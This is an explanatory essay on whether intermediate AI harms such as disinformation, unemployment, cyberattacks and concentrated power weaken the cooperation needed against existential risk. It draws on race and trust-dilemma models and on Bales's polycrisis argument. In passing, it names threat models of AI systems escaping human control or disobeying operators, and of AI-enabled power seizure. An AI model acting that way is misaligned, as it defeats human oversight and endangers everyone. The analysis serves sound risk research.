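# How intermediate AI harms could undermine the cooperation needed against existential risk

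## What are intermediate AI risks, and what is claimed about them?

Intermediate AI risks are risks of serious, society-wide harm from artificial intelligence that would fall short of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Examples include mass unemployment after rapid automation, large-scale manipulation of voters, cyberattacks that shut down hospitals or banks, and the concentration of wealth and power in a few firms or governments. Writers on AI have usually treated these risks separately from existential risk. Since 2022, several researchers have argued that the two are connected, because a society that AI has left misinformed and divided may be less able to agree on measures against an existential danger or carry them out. If so, reducing intermediate risks also reduces existential risk.

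### The basic terms

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by their scope (personal, local or global) and their intensity. A danger is "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning they would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined them as risks that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The standard example is an AI system that escapes human control and kills everyone. Both definitions require permanent damage, so a high death toll alone does not make a risk existential. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable,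 though not therefore acceptable, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

If that empire lasted forever, it would be an existential catastrophe even though people survived. This is called lock-in, a state of the world that nobody can change once it is in place. Ord writes of humanity getting "locked into a failed world with no way back". A dictatorship whose AI surveillance caught every opponent early might be an example.

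Intermediate AI risks are among those Bostrom calls endurable. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe a similar category, catastrophic risks, which starts at harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population. Their examples include disinformation campaigns that break down a shared sense of reality until people can no longer decide anything together. Intermediate risks also include smaller harms, such as a cyberattack that cripples one country's financial system.

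That example is already a loss of response capacity, meaning a society's ability to recognise a danger, agree on what to do, carry it out and keep to it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, needed all four. Recognition depends on the epistemic environment, which consists of the sources, institutions and habits people use to learn things and check them, such as newspapers, courts and repeating experiments. If citizens cannot tell a real recording of an AI accident from a fake, a society will struggle to recognise the danger, even before anyone proposes a policy.

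An existential risk factor, in Ord's terminology, is a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to, but is not itself one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives the example of a war between great powers, which need not end humanity but could push governments to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to fund the development of worse ones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord also included the loss of international cooperation caused by the threat of such a war. The EA Forum's entry *Existential risk factor* defines the opposite, a security factor, as something that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe. Ord tentatively gave better education as an example.

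AI could be a risk factor without affecting response capacity. For example, a system that helped a small group design a deadly pathogen would raise existential risk even in a country with excellent institutions. The argument about intermediate harms concerns only the loss of the ability to respond.

### Severity, date and cause

"Intermediate" describes how bad a harm is. It does not fix when the harm arrives or how advanced the AI behind it must be. For that, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen borrow three terms from the risk researcher Seth Baum. Near-term AI already exists or is on a clear path to deployment, long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and mid-term AI lies between them, with some overlap. The boundaries move, of course, and some of what was mid-term in 2022 is near-term now. Intermediate harm can come from AI of any of these periods. Long-term AI might put most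 people out of work and do nothing worse, while the whole point of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper is that near-term AI can already add to existential risk. (They call its effects "intermediate risk factors", but there the word refers to a link in a causal chain, between AI and some familiar danger such as nuclear war.)

Harms also differ in how they come about. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) adds a third category, structural risk, to the familiar two of misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that somebody does with AI, such as faking a video to disrupt politics. An accident happens when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Structural risk arises when AI changes the situation in which people make decisions, so that even competent and well-meaning people come under pressure to make dangerous or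 harmful choices.

Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI allowed one state to find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the threatened state would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis. War could follow even if no AI system malfunctioned and nobody misused one. Everyday accidents can have structural causes too. In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the self-driving car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

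Several of the harms that supposedly weaken response capacity, including job losses and monopoly, are structural by this account, meaning that no single culprit could remove them by behaving better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that many such risks call for collective action, with agreement on the problem, limits that everyone accepts, and ways to monitor and punish breaches. The worry is therefore partly circular, because these harms could weaken a society's ability to act together, which is the main remedy for them.

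### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

(1) Avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI requires response capacity.

(2) Intermediate AI harms reduce response capacity.

(3) The reduction comes early enough, and is large enough, to affect whether the catastrophe happens.

(4) So reducing those harms reduces existential risk.

A further claim about priorities often accompanies it:

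(5) This justifies moving effort towards intermediate harms.

Bostrom gives two reasons for premise (1), the need for response capacity. Nobody can learn to manage existential risks by trial and error, so people must act beforehand and bear the cost. Protection against these risks is also a global public good, which markets tend to undersupply because people can benefit without paying for it. Ord adds that it requires more coordination across countries and generations than humanity has achieved so far. How much capacity AI in particular requires is open to dispute. If one company found a cheap way to make advanced AI safe, and its rivals copied it out of self-interest, the world could manage with much less public agreement.

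Premise (2), that the harms reduce capacity, is about the effect of those harms, not of AI as a whole. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen grant that AI could help people devise and coordinate responses to existential dangers, and they do not try to work out the net effect. The premise does not depend on it. If AI translation helps diplomats while AI fakes undermine an election, reducing the number of fakes is still an improvement. The premise would be in doubt if the harms themselves strengthened capacity, which they might. A warning incident is a limited harm that reveals a larger danger and may prompt action against it. A serious but contained cyberattack by an AI system could have this effect.

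Half of premise (3) concerns timing. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that destabilising changes may come in the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with people at almost all cognitive tasks. The damage would then be present when the response is most needed. But if AI went from useful to uncontrollable in a few weeks, slow damage to institutions would hardly have time to matter. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), which analyses interacting AI harms, rules out such a sudden leap by assuming, without argument, that people can follow the pace of change.

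The other half is size, which Ord illustrates with arithmetic in his interview. If two independent disasters each have a probability of one in a hundred, the chance of both is one in ten thousand, so a rare harm that happens to coincide with a rare existential danger adds very little risk. To matter, the lesser harm has to be common or tend to arrive together with the danger. With AI, the same technical progress drives both, which gives some reason to expect them to be correlated but doesn't show how strongly.

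The step to (4) assumes that reducing a harm preserves the capacity it would have destroyed, without doing comparable damage. A government could reduce AI disinformation by licensing newspapers, and damage the epistemic environment more than the disinformation did. Some damage may also outlast its cause. Voters who stopped believing election results because of faked recordings may not trust them again after the fakes disappear. The argument therefore favours preventing harms over repairing them late, but only where prevention does not itself do comparable damage.

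### Why the claim about priorities is separate

Claim (5) compares two uses of the same effort, direct work and capacity work. Direct work, such as research on aligning advanced AI (making it pursue the goals people intend), addresses an existential danger itself. Capacity work protects or improves response capacity, and includes work on the intermediate harms that damage it.

Some invented figures show how (1) to (4) can be true and (5) false. Suppose the existential risk from AI is 10 per cent, and would be 9 per cent if intermediate harms did no damage to response capacity. A foundation can pay a hundred people. If they worked directly on existential risk, which is a small field, they would cut the risk by a hundredth, to 9.9 per cent. If they joined the many thousands already working on unemployment and disinformation, they might undo one two-hundredth of the damage, which would cut the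 risk to 9.995 per cent. In this example, intermediate harms raise existential risk and work on them lowers it, but direct work lowers it twenty times as much. The result would reverse if the hundred people found a reform that undid a fifth of the damage, because the risk would then fall to 9.8 per cent.

When Ord explained the concept, he called it "a dangerous observation", because people might use it to justify generic work on things that everyone already considers important, and neglect more specific work where an extra person makes more difference. He also worried about the opposite mistake. People who care about existential risk tend to admire someone who works on asteroids and overlook someone who tries to ease tensions between China and America, although the risk from asteroids is far below one per cent a century. So (5) may hold for only some capacity work.

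### Three claims it resembles

The claim closest to the response-capacity argument is that lesser harms can add up to an existential catastrophe by themselves. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls her version the accumulative hypothesis. On this hypothesis, many smaller AI disruptions together weaken society until a further shock, possibly a modest one, causes irreversible collapse. Bales describes a polycrisis, in which harms interact so that the total damage exceeds the sum of the parts, and the interacting harms "cause or constitute" the catastrophe. In a world with no other existential danger, such as misaligned AI or engineered pandemics, Kasirzadeh's collapse could still happen. Under the response-capacity argument, no existential catastrophe would follow in that world, because the harms only weaken the defence against other dangers. The distinction is not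 sharp, since harms that "cause" a catastrophe might do so by disabling that defence. Still, a reader who finds it far-fetched that accumulated disruption could make civilisation collapse can consistently accept (1) to (4).

According to the argument, intermediate harms matter for their own sake and also because they could undermine the cooperation needed against existential risk. Some people see the two sets of concerns as more separate. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 CNN interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that his worries differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the argument is right, the ordinary reasons to care about people who lose their jobs or their privacy still apply, but the ranking of harms changes. A biased lending system may be a grave injustice and still affect a country's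 ability to govern AI far less than a flood of fake evidence that injures few people directly.

Finally, some critics hold that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The response-capacity argument cannot support their view, because it assumes that existential catastrophe is a real danger worth averting. Anyone who thinks the danger is practically zero has no reason to care about (4).

### How the idea developed

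The parts of the argument existed before anyone combined them into an argument about AI. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe described structural risk, and Tobias Baumann wrote about risk factors for suffering on a vast scale. Ord gave existential risk factors their current name in his March 2020 book, using war as his main example.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen then applied the concept to AI that already existed. They presented the idea in March 2022 under the title *Near-term Artificial Intelligence as an Existential Risk Factor* and published the full paper that August at a conference on AI, ethics and society in Oxford. They traced causal paths from AI, through shifts in power and damage to information, to dangers Ord had listed. They rightly called the result a hypothesis, because tracing these paths supports premise (2) but does not give a figure for premise (3).

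Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) brought a related idea to a wider audience in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, warning that severe malicious use of AI could destabilise society and make other risks more likely. Kasirzadeh's paper circulated from January 2024 and later appeared in *Philosophical Studies*. In May 2025, Bales aimed only to show that a catastrophe through interacting harms is plausible enough to deserve further study. By September 2025, the accumulative view had entered an AI safety textbook, in a chapter by Grey and Segerie that classes the erosion of shared knowledge, the concentration of power and mass unemployment as "accumulative systemic risks".

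## What cooperation does existential AI risk require?

According to premise (1), avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI requires response capacity. How much capacity is needed depends on what people would have to do. Suppose, for example, that tests reveal a serious chance that the next generation of AI systems will escape human control, and that the only safe course is for everyone to stop training such systems until somebody knows how to control them.

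### Four steps and who takes them

People first have to recognise the danger. Developers will probably see it before anyone else, because they run the tests. Governments need their own experts to check what developers report, since a company has reasons to play down a fault in its product. A rival state also has to believe the warning, rather than see it as a trick to slow its own progress. The public must believe it enough to accept the sacrifices that stopping would require.

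They then have to agree on a response. In November 2023, twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which expressed concern about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, count it among the signs that governments take the danger more seriously, but the declaration did not oblige any company to stop. An agreement to stop would have to settle which systems it covers and who decides when the danger is over. Governments would negotiate these terms with each other while each sought the consent of its own legislature, companies and voters.

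Developers and governments have most of the responsibility for acting on the agreement. Developers must halt profitable work, and governments need the legal power to deal with a company that refuses.

Finally, everyone has to keep to the agreement and be able to verify that others do. Rival states must accept inspectors or other monitoring, perhaps for many years. The public matters too, because voters can elect a government that promises to abandon the agreement. Roussel and colleagues mention that a party facing a presidential election every four years may favour short-term decisions that go against the country's long-term interest.

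### When trust is enough

A small example shows why the last step is difficult. Two states must each choose between restraint and racing to build the dangerous system. The table gives invented values for each outcome to one state, and the other state faces the same choice.

| | The other state restrains itself | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

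Let *q* be the probability that the other state restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*, so restraint is the better choice only if *q* is greater than 2/3. At *q* = 0.75, restraint is worth 3 and racing 2.75. If *q* falls to 0.6, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the state races. It does so because the states trust each other less, even though the danger from AI has not changed and both would still prefer that neither raced.

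Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. It has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both states hold back, and in the other, both race.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task) has this form. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, as people who favour racing assume, then a nuclear-armed rival would have a reason to attack before the system was finished, and the system would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. A state that cared about its survival would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would hold back if it could count on others to do the same.

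Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice whenever *q* is above 1/9, so a fall from 0.75 to 0.6 wouldn't change the choice. The worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the more distrust an agreement can survive. An argument that some intermediate harm undermines cooperation must therefore show both that the harm lowers trust between states and that trust is close enough to the threshold for the fall to matter.

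States may need to trust each other to keep to the pause and also not to abuse a decisive advantage if they gain one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that tries to show it would not use such an advantage to violate a rival's sovereignty. If the rival doubts this, it may start a war to prevent the leader from gaining it.

### When trust is not enough

If racing alone is instead worth 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*. This is more than 4*q*, the value of restraint, for every possible value of *q*, so even a state that was certain of the other's restraint would race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

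Punishment could change that. If the other side detects cheating with probability *d* and imposes a penalty *F*, racing alone is worth 5 − *dF* on average. Mutual restraint can last only if this is no more than 4, so *dF* must be at least 1. A penalty of 2 with a 50% chance of detection is just enough. If the chance of detection drops to 40%, the expected penalty is 0.8, racing alone is worth 4.2, and the agreement fails.

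Trust still matters with the penalty in place. If *dF* is 2, racing alone is worth 3, as in the table, and each state again has reason to hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 2/3 likely to do the same. This assumes that nobody punishes anyone once both are racing.

According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), verification would also leave less to gain from cheating, because a cheat would find it harder to build up a large lead. However, Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance tend to expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to defeat any treaty on AI in general, since its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. They are more hopeful about a ban on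 superintelligence projects, which would stand out because they need enormous data centres.

### Which game is it?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a condition that separates the two cases. Each of two countries develops AGI either at a normal pace or at an accelerated and riskier one. Arriving first is worth *A* and arriving second is worth *B*. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still arrives first with probability *x*, which is below one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

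(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by being the only one to accelerate. If *c* exceeds this gain, mutual caution becomes stable, though mutual acceleration is still stable too. For example, if arriving first is worth 8 more than arriving second and *x* is 0.25, a country gains 2 by accelerating alone. Leaders who put *c* at 1 will race regardless, but those who put it at 3 can cooperate if they trust each other.

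Abraham and colleagues also consider repeated decisions, in which states can punish another state's cheating by accelerating their own development from then on. This threat helps sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. It helps less when AGI is close, because a state that successfully rushes to build it might leave no later rounds in which others could punish it.

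Roussel and colleagues compare how bad losing control would be with how good a safe win would be. Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, and a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. By their formulas, a state should answer a pause with a pause once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Once it is about 8.9 times as bad, the state should pause even if its rival races. Between those figures, the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result with a simpler model. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is enough to make a mutual pause stable.

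Others think the prisoner's dilemma is the right model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. The formula leaves out catastrophe because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate threat and misaligned AI as a future one. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that the dilemma is permanent, because the dangers of a rival's system are mostly invisible from outside and the benefit of an AI lead does not shrink the way the profits from overfishing do as the fish run out. The essay also concedes that the prize for winning may not be real, since a state that races is more likely to lose control of what it builds.

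The disagreement is mostly about how likely and how bad leaders believe a loss of control to be. Recognising the danger, the first step, is therefore more important than it might seem. If leaders underestimate the danger, they will see a prisoner's dilemma where a better-informed government would see a trust dilemma, and they will not stop however much they trust their rivals. The same can happen between companies. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that if less cautious companies misjudge the risks, cautious ones have less reason to expect restraint in return for their own.

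### Which harms would matter

Different intermediate harms would change different numbers in the example. Faked footage of a secret data centre could lower trust, and so could a cyberattack that one state wrongly blamed on the other. Political turmoil might do the same, because a promise is less reliable if the government that made it may fall within months.

Violations would be harder to detect if AI made it easy to forge the records that inspectors rely on, or if hackers could disable monitoring equipment. Inspection would also be hard if a handful of firms owned the data centres and had hired away the government's experts. Penalties could weaken too, because a country whose hospitals and banks all depend on one AI company can hardly shut that company down without disrupting them.

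Mass unemployment could change these numbers only indirectly, through politics, for instance by bringing to power a party that rejects foreign agreements. That may well happen, but this extra step in the argument needs its own evidence.

### Racing to the precipice

So far, each state has had only two options. A developer can also choose how much care to take while it races, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 0.3.

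A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams never negotiate, and each chooses the safety level that is best for itself given what the others do.

The risk then depends on how much the teams know about each other. The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when *µ* is 2, which means the largest possible gap in capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

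| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Some of this is unsurprising. Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. (More teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking desperate risks.)

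Counterintuitively, the risk with two teams at full enmity rises from zero to 42 per cent as they learn more about each other. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team takes only as much precaution as its lead allows. At full enmity, a lead of 1 or more lets it take every precaution, but a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Two teams that learn they are almost equally capable will both drop nearly all their precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can't tell when its rival is close behind, and the winner is very dangerous only when every team happens to be weak.

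The finding depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also let luck affect who wins. In their model, publicly known capabilities are more dangerous than privately known ones only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise public knowledge tends to reduce the danger, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less. Their example is the first atomic bomb, which the United States hurried to build partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

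So better information does not always increase response capacity. Knowing how dangerous a system is makes restraint more attractive, but knowing that a rival is only slightly behind may make it less attractive. This complicates verification, because inspectors checking that a state has stopped may also learn how far it had progressed. It also complicates premise (2), that intermediate harms reduce response capacity, because a harm that left states less sure of each other's progress could conceivably make a close race safer.

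The results on enmity are more favourable to the argument. With two teams and full information, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 23 to 42 per cent. AI-driven propaganda or cyberattacks that made two countries hate each other more could therefore increase the danger even if nobody had planned to negotiate a pause. The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of *µ* or *e*.

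### Could a few people manage it alone?

Perhaps only a few people need to take the four steps. Roussel and colleagues include only two players in their model because, they argue, superintelligence would require an immense concentration of computing power and talent. Senior scientists at a few laboratories could recognise the danger from their own tests, regardless of rumours online. A few dozen officials could negotiate, and inspectors could visit the largest data centres. The Soviet Union signed the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere even though it censored its newspapers, which suggests that such agreements don't require a freely informed public.

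Leaving the public out might even help. Voters may want their country to win the race, and elections can undo a treaty, so officials who could ignore public anger might keep an agreement longer than officials in a democracy with engaged voters. The two sides also don't have to like each other. *The IAEA Solution*, a study of technology races, describes a pact in which the weaker competitor gives up one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. In some circumstances the pact enforces itself, because both sides do better by keeping to it.

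A technical solution would require even less cooperation. If someone found a reliable way to control advanced AI that took no extra time or money, developers would adopt it for their own sake. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety would then no longer lower a team's score, and every team would choose full safety however much it hated the others. The risk of extinction could fall even as public life kept deteriorating, with mass unemployment and nobody able to tell real news from fake.

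Some of this is optimistic. The number of actors may not stay small, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that cheaper or more dispersed training would make control harder. Officials share the same epistemic environment as everyone else, and their experts may be wrong or have a stake in the answer. If the technical solution slowed developers even a little, they would again be tempted to skip it.

Even so, the objection largely succeeds for extinction. The people at the top would die with everyone else, so they have a strong reason to prevent it, and to do so they need only agree not to build a certain kind of system. But their interests don't fully match humanity's. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it otherwise. That government would build superintelligence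 if it considered Chinese dominance as bad as extinction.

### Why lock-in is different

With lock-in, the danger may be the few people who make the agreement. Katzke and Futerman observe that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well as over foreign armies, which would make a successful coup far more likely. Two governments could recognise the risk of losing control, agree to build a single system together, run it carefully and inspect each other's work. Taking all four steps may well prevent extinction, but if the governments then used the system to stay in power forever, their cooperation would have produced an existential catastrophe.

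People also need to decide what kind of long-term future to aim for. Tests can show that an AI system disobeys its operators, but not which values should govern humanity for the next ten thousand years. A small group making that decision would probably overlook things that matter to people unlike themselves, and nobody could correct the mistake after lock-in. The decision therefore seems to call for wide deliberation, in which people who would live with the result can object and be heard. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked for something similar in its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. Roussel and colleagues report that it called for a ban until there was both scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

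Wide deliberation doesn't guarantee a good choice, since a majority could freely choose to oppress a minority forever. A small group could also choose well, or could leave the decision to later generations. But someone would have to make sure it kept its word. If no court, legislature, newspaper or foreign state could discover a seizure of power and stop it, the outcome would depend on the good character of a few people and their successors. So preventing a bad lock-in seems to require at least some working institutions outside the group that controls the AI, and making a good choice about the long-term future probably requires much more.

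### What is left of premise (1)

Three versions of the premise need separate verdicts:

(1a) Avoiding any existential catastrophe from AI requires wide public agreement.

Avoiding extinction from AI requires the main developers and states to recognise the danger, agree on a response, carry it out and keep to it.

(1c) Avoiding a bad lock-in requires people outside the controlling group to be able to check and overrule it.

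(1a) is false as a general claim, because a narrow agreement or a cheap technical solution might be enough to prevent extinction. (1b) is plausible unless such a solution turns up, and it is compatible with much public confusion. (1c) is the strongest case for a broad response capacity, although it doesn't specify precisely how many people must take part.

The word "requires" is also stronger than the argument needs. Humanity might survive a reckless race by luck. Reducing intermediate harms reduces existential risk as long as response capacity makes survival, or a future that people can still change, more likely.

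Which intermediate harms matter depends on the version. Under (1b), a harm matters if it affects the people who make and enforce the agreement, for example by making officials distrust accurate warnings or preventing inspectors from detecting violations. Fake news that misled millions of voters but not these people would add little to the risk of extinction. Under (1c), the same fake news could be serious, because the voters, journalists and judges it misled are among those who would have to notice and resist a seizure of power.

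## How could lesser harms weaken the capacity to respond?

According to premise (2), intermediate AI harms reduce the capacity to respond. This effect often has to pass through several people and institutions, and it could stop at any stage. Most of the theoretical case for the premise is an attempt to describe those stages.

### The routes from AI to existential risk

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a graph of how AI that existed in 2022, or soon would, could contribute to existential risk. Arrows lead from AI to social media, cybersecurity, and states' relations with each other, with corporations and with their citizens. Further arrows lead to six sources of existential risk: nuclear weapons, pandemics, environmental damage, natural disasters, misaligned AGI and permanent repressive regimes. Some arrows pass through two general risk factors, poor political decisions and diverted resources,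 which make all kinds of danger harder to deal with.

The table lists the seven kinds of connection in the graph. The last column, which is not part of the graph, shows whether each one works by reducing response capacity.

| Connection | How it could raise existential risk | Through response capacity? |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race between states | Developers skip precautions, and the race takes money and attention from other dangers | Partly |
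| War between great powers | States develop or use nuclear or biological weapons | Mostly not |
| Malicious use of AI | Someone designs a pathogen or spreads disinformation | Only the disinformation |
| Emissions from training AI | The climate warms further | No |
| AI surveillance | A repressive regime becomes permanent | Yes, if citizens would have to resist it |
| Corporate lobbying | Companies block or weaken laws | Yes |
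| Damage to information | People cannot agree on the danger or on what to do | Yes |

So only part of the graph supports premise (2). A company that trains a large model adds to global warming even if every government works perfectly.

Damage to information begins with recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. They favour posts that provoke anger, because anger keeps people on the site. Voters become more hostile to the other side, and their representatives become less willing to compromise. A bill to restrict dangerous AI might then fail because of who proposed it, even if most legislators privately thought it sensible.

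Powerful companies can block a law more directly. In February 2021, the Australian government proposed to make Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. They eventually reached an agreement with the government, but a government that has to bargain this hard over news may struggle to halt a company's most valuable research.

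An arms race would divert already scarce resources. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Ord's observation that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, has an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's.

The graph has direct arrows from social media to pandemics and environmental damage, but none to misaligned AGI. In a pandemic, millions of people have to wear masks or accept vaccines, and misinformation can discourage them from doing so. The public doesn't have to do anything comparable to halt an AI project, so misinformation adds to the danger of misaligned AGI only through politics.

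Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also used the graph to compare the routes, and tentatively judged tension between states more important than surveillance because it affects five of the six dangers rather than one. But the number of arrows depends on how finely someone divides the boxes, and one strong connection could outweigh five weak ones. They call such conclusions highly uncertain and suggest adding numerical estimates.

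### When harms make each other worse

The graph mostly shows one harm at a time, while Bales asks what would happen if several arrived together. He starts with a world in which AI improves rapidly and spreads through the economy, the military and research, but change happens at a pace people can follow. At this point, no single actor dominates the world, and no AI pursues its goal without limit, as the imaginary system that conquers the world to make paperclips does. These conditions can change, and some of his scenarios end with a few people holding almost all power. He leaves out runaway AI at the start to test whether more ordinary harms might lead to disaster.

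His argument has three claims:

- HARMS: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
- INTERACTION: Together, these harms will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- CATASTROPHE: The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

HARMS is the easiest claim to accept. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth, but the claim doesn't require all of them. The number of harms depends partly on how we divide them, so he counts only those that it is natural and useful to consider separately. Accidents could get worse even if AI made fewer mistakes than people do, because one fault in a system that many hospitals share could close them all at once.

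Some invented figures illustrate how harms can interact. Suppose that cyberattacks and disinformation would each do 10 units of damage on their own, for a total of 20. But the cyberattacks keep officials too busy to deal with the disinformation, and the disinformation makes people ignore official advice about the cyberattacks. If each increases the other's damage by 30 per cent, each does 13 units and the total is 26.

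Preventing the cyberattacks would then reduce the total damage from 26 units to 10. That reduction of 16 units is larger than the 10 units the cyberattacks would have done alone. A harm that weakens the response to other harms is therefore worth more effort to prevent than its own damage would justify.

The harms could also reinforce each other. In Bales's example, disinformation disrupts society, which increases unemployment, which leaves people alienated and more susceptible to disinformation. In the figures above, suppose each extra unit of damage from one harm adds 0.3 units to the other. The first round adds 3 to each harm, the second 0.9 and the third 0.27, so the total levels off at about 28.6. If each unit added 0.9 instead, the total would level off at 200. At 1 or above, it would keep growing until something outside the loop stopped it. Whether the damage stays limited or becomes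 disastrous therefore depends on the strength of the connection, which nobody has estimated.

Bales concedes that one harm might even reduce others, since a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation. If the accident did 10 units of damage and the new rules cut the damage from disinformation from 10 units to 7, preventing the accident would reduce total damage by only 7 units, from 17 to 10. If the rules cut five such harms by 30 per cent each, they would prevent 15 units of damage, more than the accident did. Bales sets such cases aside because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong, and he expects harmful interactions to dominate when they do. This is reasonable for his purpose, but it leaves open whether harmful or beneficial interactions are more common.

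### Four ways to lose capacity

To support INTERACTION, Bales describes four ways AI harms could reduce a society's ability to deal with problems of any kind. This part of his argument bears most directly on premise (2).

Unemployment and inequality could break the social contract. Bales draws on books by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As inequality grows, more people try to join the elite to escape relative poverty and gain a share of its power, and many fail. Those who fail, such as law graduates whose expected careers have gone to AI, may try to overthrow the elite with support from others who feel abandoned. The result may be years of unrest or an attempted coup. A government facing this would have trouble keeping any long-term agreement, let alone one that required voters to give up the economic benefits of more advanced AI. This outcome depends on many steps,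 though, and a government might prevent the first by sharing the gains from AI widely.

Institutions could also become exhausted. At the height of the Covid pandemic, British hospitals had little capacity left for anything else. Similarly, if a government has fifty experts on advanced AI and forty spend the year tracing cyberattacks, only ten are left to examine a developer's warning about its next system. A series of emergencies may also produce disaster fatigue, in which people become less resilient and stop believing that they can improve matters. But exhaustion follows only if emergencies grow faster than the capacity to handle them. Governments can hire more experts, and AI itself might increase what the state can do, as Bales acknowledges.

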